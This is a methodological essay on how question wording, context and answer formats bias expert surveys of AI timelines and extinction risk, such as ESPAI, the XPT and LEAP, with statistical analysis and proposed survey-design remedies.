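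A misreading could have the same effect. Some respondents may have taken the question to mean "if humans cannot control AI, how likely is extinction?", which would justify a higher number. Others may have thought that losing control of AI nearly amounts to "disempowerment". Interviews with a few dozen respondents would probably show how common these readings are.

The result weakens one step in the reasoning of AI Impacts, which argues in its FAQ that if some people give at least 5% to a specific version of the danger, the general danger must be at least 5% too. A specific danger can't be more probable than the general one that includes it, but respondents who saw the general version gave lower probabilities than those who saw the specific one. This has little effect on the conclusion here, because the median for the general version was 5% anyway. It would matter if a future survey asked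 only about loss of control and reported the answer as a minimum for all extinction risk from AI.

### An example that made no difference

Not every change in context affects answers. ESPAI defined AI safety research, listed four examples, including research on long-term existential risks, and then asked how much society should prioritize it. In 2023, a random half of those who received the question also saw a fifth example, about identifying and reducing bias in AI models. This example might have attracted people who care about discrimination but not about extinction, or put off people with the opposite priorities.

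Grace and colleagues found no significant difference among the 1,329 people who answered (*p* = 0.56). The two averages were 3% of a standard deviation apart (*d* = −0.03). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.08, so any effect on the average was at most about a seventh of a point on the five-point scale. That is good evidence that this particular example hardly affects overall support for safety research.

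However, this was a mild test, because respondents had already read a definition and four examples, and a fifth could add little. Removing the example about existential risk, or all the examples, would have been a stronger test. The new example may also have attracted some people and put off others in equal measure, leaving the average unchanged.

A safety researcher and a researcher of algorithmic bias can both answer "more" while wanting more of different things. An example may matter more when it gives people a reference point for a number they find hard to judge. In another study, for instance, examples of rare dangers sharply lowered the public's estimates of extinction risk.

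### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Some critics object to the survey as a whole. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. Dietterich told Scientific American that many of them are asked "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". The argument, with its unstated steps filled in, is roughly this:

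1. Some questions tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts.
2. The questions ask how much to worry about extinction, and so treat it as a serious possibility.
3. People who accept this starting point give higher probabilities than they otherwise would.
4. Almost any result can therefore support an alarming conclusion.

The first step holds for the five-outcome question. A researcher who sees a 50% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 6% chance of disaster if it does, should answer 6%, although the overall risk from HLMI is 3%. But the three extinction questions do not assume that HLMI will exist, and their medians were the same or higher, so the assumption is unlikely to have produced the 5% figure.

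The last step of this argument goes too far, because respondents were free to write zero. According to AI Impacts, a quarter of them gave extremely bad outcomes a 0% chance in the 2022 round. If three quarters had done so, the median would have been 0% instead of the reported 5%. Dietterich is right, though, that such a survey is a poor substitute for a careful analysis of each risk, which is the research Dietterich would rather see funded.

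The objection is strongest at the third step, the claim about item context. Human extinction is the only example of an "extremely bad" outcome in the five-outcome question, and all three versions of the later question also mention extinction. AI Impacts has varied the cause and the time limit, but it has not tried a version with a different example, such as a worldwide dictatorship, or with no example. So its experiments cannot show whether mentioning extinction raises the answers.

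Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who later regretted taking part, complained to Scientific American that the survey does not specify how AI would cause extinction. His criticism is fair, since the omission makes the answers harder to interpret. But the one version that did specify a cause produced higher estimates, so more detail would not necessarily lower them.

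Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that there should be at least one survey about it. Her reply justifies asking the question but does not show that the way of asking is neutral.

AI Impacts comes closer to an answer in its FAQ, where it responds to a different concern: that people who disliked the focus on extinction might have quit the survey. It says half of respondents were asked about "everyday risks from AI", such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

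The reply is only partly convincing. This half of the respondents rated the eleven worrying scenarios, some of which are far from everyday. One describes a powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, and another describes AI helping dangerous groups make engineered viruses. These respondents had not yet read the word "extinction", but they had just considered eleven ways AI might go wrong. If context makes people more pessimistic, these scenarios could easily have done so.

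### A comparison already in the data

AI Impacts has in effect already run an experiment on whether earlier questions affect later answers. It randomly chose which respondents would rate the eleven scenarios before giving the probability of an extremely bad outcome. About half of those who answered the five-outcome question had rated the scenarios, so an analyst could compare the two groups' answers.

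Grace and colleagues do not report this comparison, and no one else seems to have published it, although the anonymized answers are public. With about 1,350 people in each half, even a difference of about four percentage points in the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance would be statistically significant.

Rating the scenarios may bring dangers to mind and raise the probability respondents give to an extremely bad outcome. It could also lower that probability, if respondents who have just worried about deepfakes and inequality decide that the likely harms are serious but limited and move some of their probability from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad". The analyst should therefore compare all five outcomes, using means as well as medians.

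The analyst would also need to account for what the other half saw. At each stage of the survey, respondents received one of several sets of questions, which AI Impacts shows in a map of the survey. If some people in the other half had just answered a different set of worrying questions, such as whether AI systems in 2043 will take actions to attain power, the analyst would be comparing two alarming contexts. A small difference would then be weak evidence about the effect of alarm. The best comparison group would be people whose previous questions had nothing to do with danger.

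This comparison could also help explain why the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9% between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. If researchers had become more optimistic, one would expect the means for the two direct extinction questions to fall too, but neither fell by a similar amount. The mean went from 15.7% to 16.2% for the general version and from 20.5% to 19.4% for the version about control.

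Something specific to the question with five outcomes may therefore have changed, and its context is an obvious candidate. AI Impacts says it changed the order and flow of the questions between the two rounds, and the 2023 round included new questions about potential risks. However, the scenarios would need a very large effect to explain the whole fall. If people who did not see them still averaged 14%, those who did would have to average about 4%.

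Other explanations are at least as plausible. Only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey, compared with 95% in 2023, so the people who reached the extinction questions in 2022 may have been unusual. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was also 9% in 2016, so 2022 may have been the exception. If the two halves of the 2023 sample have nearly the same mean, the scenarios cannot have caused the fall.

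## How the answer format moves dates and probabilities

Two AI researchers with the same view of when HLMI will arrive can give ESPAI different dates because it asks one for years and the other for probabilities. The answer format, which includes the units, the number of boxes and any figures the survey supplies, is therefore itself a method.

If everyone uses the same format and it shifts their answers equally, the average changes but the correlations between answers do not. But a format can also affect some people more than others. One respondent may stick to round numbers between 10 and 50 while another uses the whole scale, and if these habits carry over from question to question, the answers will correlate. Pooling answers from two formats, as the published ESPAI forecasts do, creates a correlation even if the shift is uniform within each format.

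### Seventeen years or thirty-four

Both formats ask for points on the same curve, which shows how the probability of an event rises over time. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) call the formats logically equivalent in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, but their respondents in the 2016 round did not treat them as equivalent on any of the forecasting questions.

In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that answers in the fixed-years format implied an even chance of HLMI within 34 years (by 2057), while answers in the fixed-probabilities format implied 17 years (by 2040). The published date of 2047 comes from averaging the curves of 837 people who used the first format and 875 who used the second, so a survey with only one format would have produced a different headline date. The 17-year gap between formats is larger than the forecast's 13-year shift between the 2022 and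 2023 rounds.

The fixed-years format produced later dates than the fixed-probabilities format in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, and in a separate 2019 survey. In the 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked 289 researchers when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The fixed-probabilities format shortened the predicted wait by 43%, compared with 29% in 2016. (The article's text gives 57%, apparently because someone read the coefficient, a drop of 0.57 in the logarithm of the wait, as a percentage.)

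Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites these results to mention that none of their significant predictors would remain significant after a correction for the number of predictors tested. This is a minor concern for the format effect, because three other surveys also found it.

The effect is just as clear in the raw answers, so curve fitting did not cause it. The table shows the medians Adamczewski published for the 2023 round.

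| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed probabilities** | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| **Fixed years** | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The fixed-years format doubles the wait for HLMI, from five years to ten for a 10% chance and from 20 years to 40 for a 50% chance. For FAOL, the two formats can be compared directly only at 10%, where the wait is 40 years in one format and 50 in the other. The fixed-years median never gets near 50%, so we can't measure the gap at 50% from the raw medians.

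The answer format also affects forecasts of nearer, more concrete events. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job of a retail salesperson within 20 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents put the 50% point at 20 years or sooner.

Neither the 2016 team nor the 2023 team knows which format is more accurate. Averaging the two is therefore reasonable, but if one format is much more accurate, the average is less accurate than that format alone.

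### Anchoring on the numbers supplied

One likely cause is anchoring, a tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

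In ESPAI's fixed-years format, respondents give the probability of an event within 10, 20 and 40 years. They may assume that the answer lies within that period and spread moderate probabilities across it. In the fixed-probabilities format, they give the years by which the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and may start with the near future and work outwards. The 90% question also implies that the event will become almost certain at some point. Respondents who doubt this can give low probabilities in the fixed-years format.

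Anchoring can't fully explain the answers, because respondents gave different probabilities for HLMI and FAOL even though both questions asked about 10 and 20 years. The median answers were 10% and 30% for HLMI, and 0% and 2% for FAOL.

A change between two surveys hints that the choice of years matters. In the fixed-years format, the 2016 survey asked for the chance that AI would reach various milestones within 10, 20 and 50 years. For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues changed these periods to 1, 5 and 10 years. A respondent who writes 50% in the last box is therefore giving the chance of reaching the milestone within 50 years in the 2016 survey, but within 10 years in the 2019 survey.

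Forecasts for 13 of the 18 shared milestones moved earlier between the two surveys, some by a lot. The date for a novel by an AI on the New York Times best-seller list moved from 2059 to 2034. The 2016 question required only that a milestone be feasible, while the 2019 question required that someone had publicly reached it. Because this higher bar should have made the dates later, Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers had changed their minds. But the shorter periods could also have made the dates earlier.

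Among people who took part in both surveys, those in the fixed-probabilities format, who saw no years, gave later dates for the milestones the second time (*p* = 0.041). This fits the anchoring explanation, but it is weak evidence because the panel had only 41 people and the higher bar would itself push dates back. Language models had also improved a great deal by 2019, which is a good reason to expect a best-selling novel sooner. Comparing the two formats separately among the far more numerous other respondents would show how much the change of periods contributed.

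### When will AI have experiences?

A survey on a different subject suggests that the format effect is not universal. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, and others gave years for fixed probabilities.

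| Fixed dates: researchers' median probability | Fixed probabilities: researchers' median year |
|---|---|
| 1% in 2024 | 10% by 2030 |
| 25% by 2034 | 50% by 2050 |
| 70% by 2100 | 90% by 2100 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the formats in the date of an even chance (*p* = 0.88). The test seems to have combined researchers with the public. The raw medians for researchers are less clear-cut. By 2100, the fixed-dates format gives 70% and the fixed-probabilities format gives 90%. A straight line between the fixed-dates medians for 2034 and 2100 reaches 50% in about 2071, two decades later than the fixed-probabilities median of 2050. The formats differ in the same direction in ESPAI. At 10% the order reverses, with the fixed-dates medians reaching that level in about 2028, slightly before the fixed-probabilities median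 of 2030.

The choice of dates may explain why the test found nothing. No date fell between 2034 and 2100, so for many respondents in that format, the year when the chance reached 50% had to be interpolated across that 66-year gap using the fitted curve. This adds noise, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

Respondents could not answer "never" in the survey's fixed-probabilities format. Yet in a separate question, the researchers gave a median probability of 10% that AI will never have subjective experience. Anyone who thinks "never" is more than 10% likely cannot truthfully give a year for the 90% probability. Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made forecasts in that format too early. In ESPAI, respondents could write "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years.

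### How pooling two formats creates a correlation

Each ESPAI respondent kept the same format throughout, and people in the fixed-years format tend to give later dates for everything. When an analyst pools the two format groups, dates for different events will therefore tend to be positively correlated, even if respondents' opinions about those events are unrelated.

The size of this effect follows from the design. Suppose that the two groups are equally large and that, within each, the answers to two timing questions have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of *r*. On both questions, the average in the fixed-years group is *d* standard deviations later. Each group's average then lies *d*/2 from the overall average, which adds (*d*/2)², or *d*²/4, to the variance of each answer. It adds the same amount to the covariance, because one group is late on both questions and the other is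 early on both. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

pooled r = (r + d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

With a *d* of 0.7, a correlation of zero becomes 0.11 and a correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.38. In the earlier formula for common method variance, the format would account for 11% of the variance in each answer and affect both answers identically.

Adamczewski's percentiles show that a *d* of 0.7 is realistic for HLMI. The answers stretch much further above the median than below it, so logarithms are more suitable. In the fixed-probabilities format, the 15th percentile for a 50% chance was 7 years and the 85th was 50 years. The natural logarithm of 50/7 is 1.97, and these percentiles lie 2.07 standard deviations apart in a normal distribution, so one standard deviation is about 0.95. The medians of 20 and 40 years differ by 0.69 in logarithms, and dividing this by 0.95 gives a *d* of 0.73.

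The same calculation gives about 0.2 for FAOL, where only the 10% dates are comparable. It gives about 1 for retail salespeople, because the median date in one format is the 85th percentile in the other. The next table shows the effect of each value.

| Correlation within each format | Pooled, d = 0.2 | Pooled, d = 0.7 | Pooled, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −0.29 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
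| 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

These figures are calculated from the survey's design and are not published findings. They assume that answers vary equally in both formats and that *d* is the same for both questions. If *d* differs, the product of the two values replaces *d*² in the numerator, so a small format gap on either question makes the numerator smaller. The calculation applies only to pairs of dates that one person gave, such as HLMI and a narrow task, or two of the four jobs. This excludes HLMI and FAOL, because AI Impacts put those questions to different people.

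The 2019 survey allows a rough check. Zhang and colleagues predicted each person's milestone dates from their date for human-level machine intelligence, with both on a logarithmic scale. The coefficient was 0.067, with a standard error of 0.165. If the two sets of opinions were unrelated, the spreads were similar and people kept one format for both, pooling should have produced a coefficient of about 0.1. The 95% confidence interval, about −0.26 to 0.39, includes both that value and zero, so the result is compatible with a format effect or with none. It does count against a strong general habit of giving early or late dates for everything, which would have produced a larger coefficient.

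The format gap weakens the measured correlation between dates and risk. Everyone answered the five-outcome question in the same format, so the gap affects only the dates, where it acts as noise. With a *d* of 0.7, a correlation of −0.30 between the HLMI date and the probability of an extremely bad outcome would shrink to −0.28, a negligible change.

### From 5% to one in fifteen million

Probabilities of rare events can depend on the format far more than dates do. After the XPT, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public with college degrees. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critique on an online forum, people who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Another group first saw examples of unlikely events, such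 as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. (Grace and colleagues describe the experiment as being about the risk from AI.)

The two groups differed in both the examples they saw and the form of their answers, so the comparison can't show which mattered. The examples may account for most of the difference in their answers. An answer of 5% makes extinction 15,000 times as likely as death by lightning in the example, which few people would have noticed without seeing the lightning figure. But the form of the answer may also matter. People who fill in a percentage tend to write a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. People who fill in "1 in X" can write a million as easily as a hundred. Separating the two effects would take four groups, so that each form of answer is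 tested with and without the examples.

ESPAI asks for percentages and gives no examples of rare events, so its 5% might have the same weakness. In its FAQ, AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt this:

1. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5.
2. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if these were also clumsy attempts to express tiny probabilities.
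3. People who have thought a lot about the subject have probably met other examples of rare events, yet they give similar or somewhat higher estimates.
4. As far as AI Impacts knows, the effect has appeared in only one study, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable.

The first reason fails when applied to the public. Their median was also 5%, not 0 or 1, yet a comparable group gave 1 in 15 million when the format changed. Evidently, the format can raise answers even when people aren't rounding up a tiny number. They may have no number in mind until the format helps them form one. The second reason fails in the same way, because a median of 5% means that half of the public also gave 5% or more.

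The third reason is somewhat persuasive, but people who think a lot about AI risk may do so because it worries them. They are also more likely to read other people's estimates of 10% or 20% than the odds of dying by lightning.

The fourth reason is the best. Lower answers are not automatically better, and an example like lightning can also act as an anchor. The XPT superforecasters, who are used to working with small probabilities, put the risk of extinction from AI alone at 0.38%, which is 57,000 times the public's lower figure for extinction. So the lower figure looks at least as questionable as the higher one.

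Grace and colleagues add that AI researchers' quantitative training may make them less susceptible. That is plausible, but an effect far smaller than a factor of 750,000 could still be large. If examples and a new format lowered researchers' answers by a factor of only ten, the median would fall from 5% to 0.5%. Nobody has published such an experiment with AI researchers, so the public's result is a reason to test the 5% but not to replace it with a smaller number.

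### Five boxes for the future of humanity

The number of answer options can also shift probabilities. In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that when people divide 100% among several outcomes, they lean towards equal shares. They proposed that people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, but even experts in decision analysis showed it.

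A simple formula captures the idea. If *n* is the number of boxes, *b* the probability a person would give after full reflection, and *w* the weight of the equal shares, then

answer = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × b

ESPAI's question about the long-run effects of HLMI has five boxes, so an equal split puts 20% in each. Someone who believes extremely bad outcomes have a probability of 3.3%, and gives the equal split a weight of 10%, will answer 5%. With three boxes the same person would answer 6.3%, and with ten boxes 4%. If the weight were 20%, an answer of 5% would reflect a belief of only 1.25%. This bias toward an equal split therefore tends to make rare outcomes look more probable, and could account for a good part of the 5%.

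Nobody can believe in a negative probability, so a person who answers 5% can have given the equal share of 20% a weight of at most 25%. Zhang and colleagues used the same five boxes in 2019 and got a median of 2%, which caps the weight at 10% for anyone who gave that answer. In the same survey, 11% of respondents put all their probability in the two good boxes, so equal shares had no visible pull on them.

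The bias may also help explain why the direct question about extinction produced a higher mean. That question effectively has two outcomes (extinction or similar disempowerment, and everything else), so an equal share is 50%. If beliefs and weights were the same for both questions, the formula would raise a mean of 9% to 9% + 30% × *w*. The mean for the broadest version was 16.2%, which requires *w* to be 24%.

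But if the weight had been 24% for everyone, the median would also have risen from 5% to about 12%, and it stayed at 5%. The results fit better if many people roughly repeated their earlier answer and a minority moved well towards fifty-fifty. Grace and colleagues could check the individual answers for this minority, which should appear as a cluster at or near 50%.

### Three scenarios for 2030

A dispute about LEAP in late 2025 concerned how its organizers had divided possible AI progress into scenarios. One of the panel's first questions described three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, make a three-minute song as good as a record label's, and run household robots that load a dishwasher.

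The forum critic objected that even this scenario requires a lot of progress, and that no option described stagnation or modest improvement. A respondent who expected little to happen had to choose a scenario with capable household robots, and the critic feared that the options would anchor people's answers. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so that part of the slow scenario has proved less ambitious than the critic thought. Different options might still have produced different answers.

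A LEAP report author, replying in a personal capacity, said that respondents had to choose the scenario that would match reality *best*, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author thought the panel could understand this, and argued that more scenarios would lengthen the survey and tire respondents, which also lowers the quality of answers. The author added that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes, and that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

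The reply deals well with the charge that pessimists about progress had no valid answer. It is weaker on anchoring, because people can understand the options perfectly and still lean towards giving each an equal share, as Fox and Clemen's decision analysts did. On average, the experts gave 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. If the organizers had split the slow scenario into "hardly any progress" and "slow progress", equal shares would have given the two together a half instead of a third. If the experts' answers put a 20% weight on equal shares, the split would raise the combined figure by about three percentage points, and a 50% weight would raise it by about eight. So the missing option probably didn't distort the results much, unless the experts had very little idea what to expect.

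The critic found a clearer error in how the organizers reported the answers. They presented them as the probability of each scenario, but the question asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure of it can both answer 30%. The predicted share equals a probability only in special cases, such as when the panel will be unanimous and respondents average over the possible outcomes. Someone who sees a 30% chance of a unanimous vote for "slow" would then answer 30%.

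The organizers asked the question indirectly so they could reward accurate forecasts, since a later vote of the panel can settle the answer. But they had presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. After the criticism, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose that scenario. The author who replied also said that LEAP includes experiments on how its questions are framed, with results to follow.

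## Remedies in the design of a survey

Psychologists who study method bias recommend dealing with it in the design of the questionnaire. Some remedies reduce the bias, for example by giving respondents time to forget an earlier answer. Others only spread the bias evenly or measure its size, so a survey can use several remedies and still publish a biased median.

### Waiting before the next question

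A researcher who predicts today when HLMI will arrive and estimates the risk of catastrophe four weeks later will probably have forgotten the exact date they gave and be in a different mood. Separating the questions in time is therefore meant to reduce bias from the consistency motif and passing moods. Podsakoff and colleagues consider it unclear whether a delay also reduces bias from lasting habits, such as agreeing readily or choosing extreme answers.

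The meta-analyses they collected show only a modest effect from a delay between the questions. Correlations between two favourable variables, such as job satisfaction and good performance, were on average 1.21 times as large when people gave both answers at once as when they gave them at different times. The ratio was higher for two unfavourable variables, but correlations between a favourable predictor and an unfavourable outcome were slightly stronger with a delay. If the ratio of 1.21 applied to the correlation of −0.25 between AGI dates and risk estimates at the 2026 meeting on existential risk, a delay would weaken it only to −0.21.

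Short delays don't seem to reduce the bias. Podsakoff and colleagues report that in earlier studies, gaps of three weeks to a month weakened correlations appreciably, but a gap of one hour, about the length of the Harvard event, did not.

A long delay gives real beliefs time to change. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, ESPAI's HLMI date moved earlier by nearly a year per month, if the change was steady. A shift that is the same for everyone does not change correlations, but people who follow the news differently will change their minds by different amounts. Let *s* be the correlation between people's views on the HLMI date now and four weeks later. If ρ is the correlation between date and risk when both are measured on the same day, the correlation when they are measured four weeks apart will be roughly *s* × ρ. If *s* is 0.84, a correlation of −0.25 shrinks to −0.21, and an analyst might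 mistakenly attribute that drop to the removal of bias.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that asking the same people the same question twice may help to distinguish real updating from noise. The repeated answers also provide an estimate of *s*, which will be too high if people remember and repeat their first answer.

Some respondents also drop out between waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 23% fewer experts completed LEAP's second wave than its first, and 4% fewer completed the third than the second. A survey of US adults in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) had 1,999 respondents in its first wave, 1,399 in its second and 1,036 in its third, with the waves 28 days apart. The US adults received less than a dollar per survey, while LEAP pays experts about $167, so good pay evidently does not prevent early losses.

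### Distance within one sitting

An easier option is to put other questions between related ones. In the 2009 experiment by Weijters and colleagues, two similar items on the same subject correlated at 0.62 when adjacent and at 0.35 when at least six items apart. An item and its reverse correlated at −0.06 when adjacent and at −0.26 when further apart. The second result is surprising if people are trying to be consistent, because they should then notice adjacent opposites and give them opposite answers. Many may have repeated the same position on the scale, so distance may help more against careless answering than against the consistency motif.

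Johnson and colleagues (2011) put filler questions between parts of a measure of how people evaluate themselves. The share of variance in job satisfaction that this measure explained fell by 31%, which corresponds to a drop of about 17% in the correlation. They changed the answer formats at the same time, so the fillers may have caused only part of the drop. Fillers also lengthen a survey and tire respondents.

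ESPAI already puts most of the survey between its five-outcome question and its extinction question. But a probability of 5% is easier to remember than a tick on a rating scale, so separating the questions may reduce bias less in forecasts than it did in these experiments.

A cover story presents two parts of a questionnaire as unrelated studies so that respondents won't look for a connection. Few AI researchers would believe this about two sets of questions on the future of AI. A distracting task in the middle of the survey needs no deception. Rubenstein and colleagues privately described to Podsakoff and colleagues an experiment that tested whether such a task could weaken correlations as much as a two-week gap or the use of different sources. A five-minute task did so for none of 39 correlations, a 7.5-minute task for 20, and a ten-minute task for 12.

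At seven and a half minutes, the distraction task worked for all four correlations between attitudes, which is encouraging because views on AI risk resemble attitudes. But the result needs replication, because a longer distraction worked less well than a shorter one when it should work at least as well. A task of seven and a half minutes would take up almost half of a 16-minute survey.

### Changing the answer format

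Some people stay near the middle of every scale and others choose the ends. Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001) found that five such response styles accounted for 27% of the variance in the size of correlations among 14 measures of consumers' attitudes and habits. Using a different answer format for each topic should make it harder for people to carry a response style from one answer to the next.

The evidence for varying the response scales within a survey is mixed. A 2013 review found that the correlation between helpfulness at work and performance ratings was 39% larger in studies that used the same number of scale points for both. It did not find that using the same type of scale, such as agreement or frequency, strengthened correlations. Designers also cannot always vary the type of scale, since a frequency scale suits questions about behaviour but not questions about beliefs.

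Grace and colleagues gave up this remedy for ESPAI's timing questions to avoid confusing people, a real danger given how many participants wrote probabilities that fell over time. The choice has a cost. If the formats differ by 0.7 standard deviations, pooling them raises a correlation of 0.30 to 0.38. If the software instead drew a format separately for every question, the format would add variance to each answer but no covariance, and the pooled correlation would be

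0.30 / (1 + 0.7²/4) = 0.27

Two unrelated dates would correlate at zero instead of 0.11. But an analyst can avoid the problem without confusing anyone by calculating the correlation within each format group and averaging the results, so ESPAI's choice had little downside.

A split ballot gives each format to a random half of the respondents. This shows how the format affects the answers, but not which format is right. Averaging the two sets of answers doesn't show that either.

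### Balancing and shuffling the questions

Balancing worried statements with reassuring ones is meant to counter acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. If someone adds 0.2 points of agreement to every answer, the excess disappears when the analyst subtracts the average for one kind of statement from the average for the other, but it remains in the result for each statement. Field reported agreement with each statement separately, so the balanced wording helps reveal acquiescence but does not remove it from the headline figure of 78%.

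Wording can greatly change the correlation between measures. Harris and Bladen (1994) found an average correlation of 0.50 between measures of stress and job satisfaction, which fell to 0.21 when they controlled for positive and negative wording. Reversed items introduce errors of their own, since people who overlook a "not" answer the opposite of what they mean. Negative items can then correlate with one another and appear to measure a separate opinion. Mathews and Shepherd (2002) found that warning respondents about such items reduced careless answers but did not eliminate them.

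Randomizing the order of questions is meant to address item-context effects, but it mostly averages them across respondents. In a 1996 experiment by Harrison and colleagues, ratings of how favourable an outcome was and how fair it was had a correlation of 0.10 when they appeared among positive questions and 0.50 when they appeared among negative ones. If a survey randomly assigned half its respondents to each context, and the two halves had similar averages and spreads, the overall correlation would be about 0.30, which is not accurate for either half.

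If the software records the order of the questions, an analyst can compare respondents who saw different orders and measure the effect. When two questions are put in random order, half of the respondents answer each one first, but with twenty questions only one respondent in twenty answers a given question first. Leaving out a suspect question for a random half of respondents is therefore a better test of its influence than shuffling the whole survey. It also avoids orders that make no sense, such as a question about HLMI before its definition.

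### Anonymity and interviews

Anonymity is meant to reduce social desirability bias. An employee of an AI company may hesitate to put the risk of extinction at 20% under their own name, and an academic may worry about sounding alarmist. Podsakoff and colleagues (2003) explained that this bias can shift average answers as well as create or hide associations. Anonymity does not address bias from implicit theories or the context of a question. Lelkes and colleagues (2012) found that complete anonymity led people to admit more undesirable behaviour, but also to report less accurately and make less effort.

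Complete anonymity also prevents an analyst from linking one person's answers across two waves. Respondents can solve this by making up a code and entering it each time, although some will forget theirs.

Interviews with test respondents can reveal misunderstood questions. AI Impacts asks test respondents to talk aloud while taking the survey, explaining what they think each question means and how they arrive at an answer. If one person in ten misreads a question, 20 interviews have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one person who misreads it. The interviews can't show precisely how common a misreading is, but a designer who finds one can reword the question.

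A corrected question no longer matches earlier rounds, which is why AI Impacts kept the mistaken 40-year limit for HLMI. For a single round, AI Impacts could give the old wording to a random half of respondents and the new wording to the other half, which would show how much of any change comes from the correction.

Podsakoff and colleagues also recommend clarifying vague ideas with examples, but background information can anchor respondents' answers. LEAP told its experts that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, and their median forecast for 2030 was 18%. A later version of the same source put that starting share at about 4.1%. Given that figure, experts who expected a ninefold increase would have answered 37%, while those who expected a rise of 16 percentage points would have answered 20%.

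### Four surveys against the list

The table compares the published methods of four surveys. The LEAP column is based on the main text of the panel's first report, and the XPT column is based on short accounts by Grace and colleagues and AI Impacts. The organizers may therefore have used remedies that the table marks "Not described".

| Remedy | Effect on the bias | ESPAI (2023) | Field | XPT | LEAP |
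|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation in time | Reduces it | None, one sitting | None, a reading of under five minutes between two ratings | Participants could revise forecasts after exchanging arguments | Monthly surveys on different topics |
| Separation within a sitting | Reduces it | Extinction question at the end | Nine statements in one block | Not described | Written reasons for each forecast |
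| Varied answer formats | May reduce it | One timing format per person, two across the sample | One agreement scale for all nine statements | Percentages and "1 in X" compared in a separate public survey | Probabilities, percentiles and single estimates |
| Balanced wording | Averages it | All eleven scenarios negative | Both kinds, reported separately | Asks for forecasts, not agreement | Asks for forecasts, not agreement |
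| Random order or omission | Averages or reveals it | Random questions within fixed stages | Random reading, order of statements not described | Not described | Not described |
| Anonymity | May reduce it | Promised anonymized results | Collected no personal information | Not described | Records affiliations and links each person's surveys |
| Interviews about wording | Reduces it | New questions tested | Statements based on 42 earlier interviews, no test described | Not described | Detailed rules for settling each question, no interviews described |

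ESPAI is better at revealing bias than at reducing it, since each person answers everything within about 16 minutes. LEAP best protects against the influence of remembered answers. Its median expert spends 44 minutes on five or six questions, and an analyst can compare answers given a month apart. But its organizers need to know who the participants are, which rules out complete anonymity. Field's survey is the most exposed to bias, because respondents rated all nine statements together on the same scale.

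No survey could apply all of these remedies at once, because some work against each other. For example, Podsakoff and colleagues point out that a shorter questionnaire keeps respondents motivated but makes it easier for them to remember their earlier answers.

### Sixteen minutes in two sessions

ESPAI could reduce or measure its main biases without taking more of anyone's time by splitting the survey into two sessions four weeks apart, each lasting eight minutes (a rough guess). As in 2023, 1,714 people would forecast HLMI and 774 would forecast FAOL.

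| Session | Questions | Minutes | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prior thought about AI and its social impacts | 1 | Everyone |
| 1 | HLMI date | 2 | Random half of the HLMI group |
| 1 | Four occupations and the last job | 3 | Random half of the FAOL group |
| 1 | FAOL date | 2 | The whole FAOL group |
| 2 | Five long-run outcomes | 2 | Random half of everyone |
| 2 | HLMI date | 2 | The other half of the HLMI group |
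| 2 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, broadest wording | 1 | Everyone |
| 2 | Eleven worrying scenarios | 2 | Everyone |

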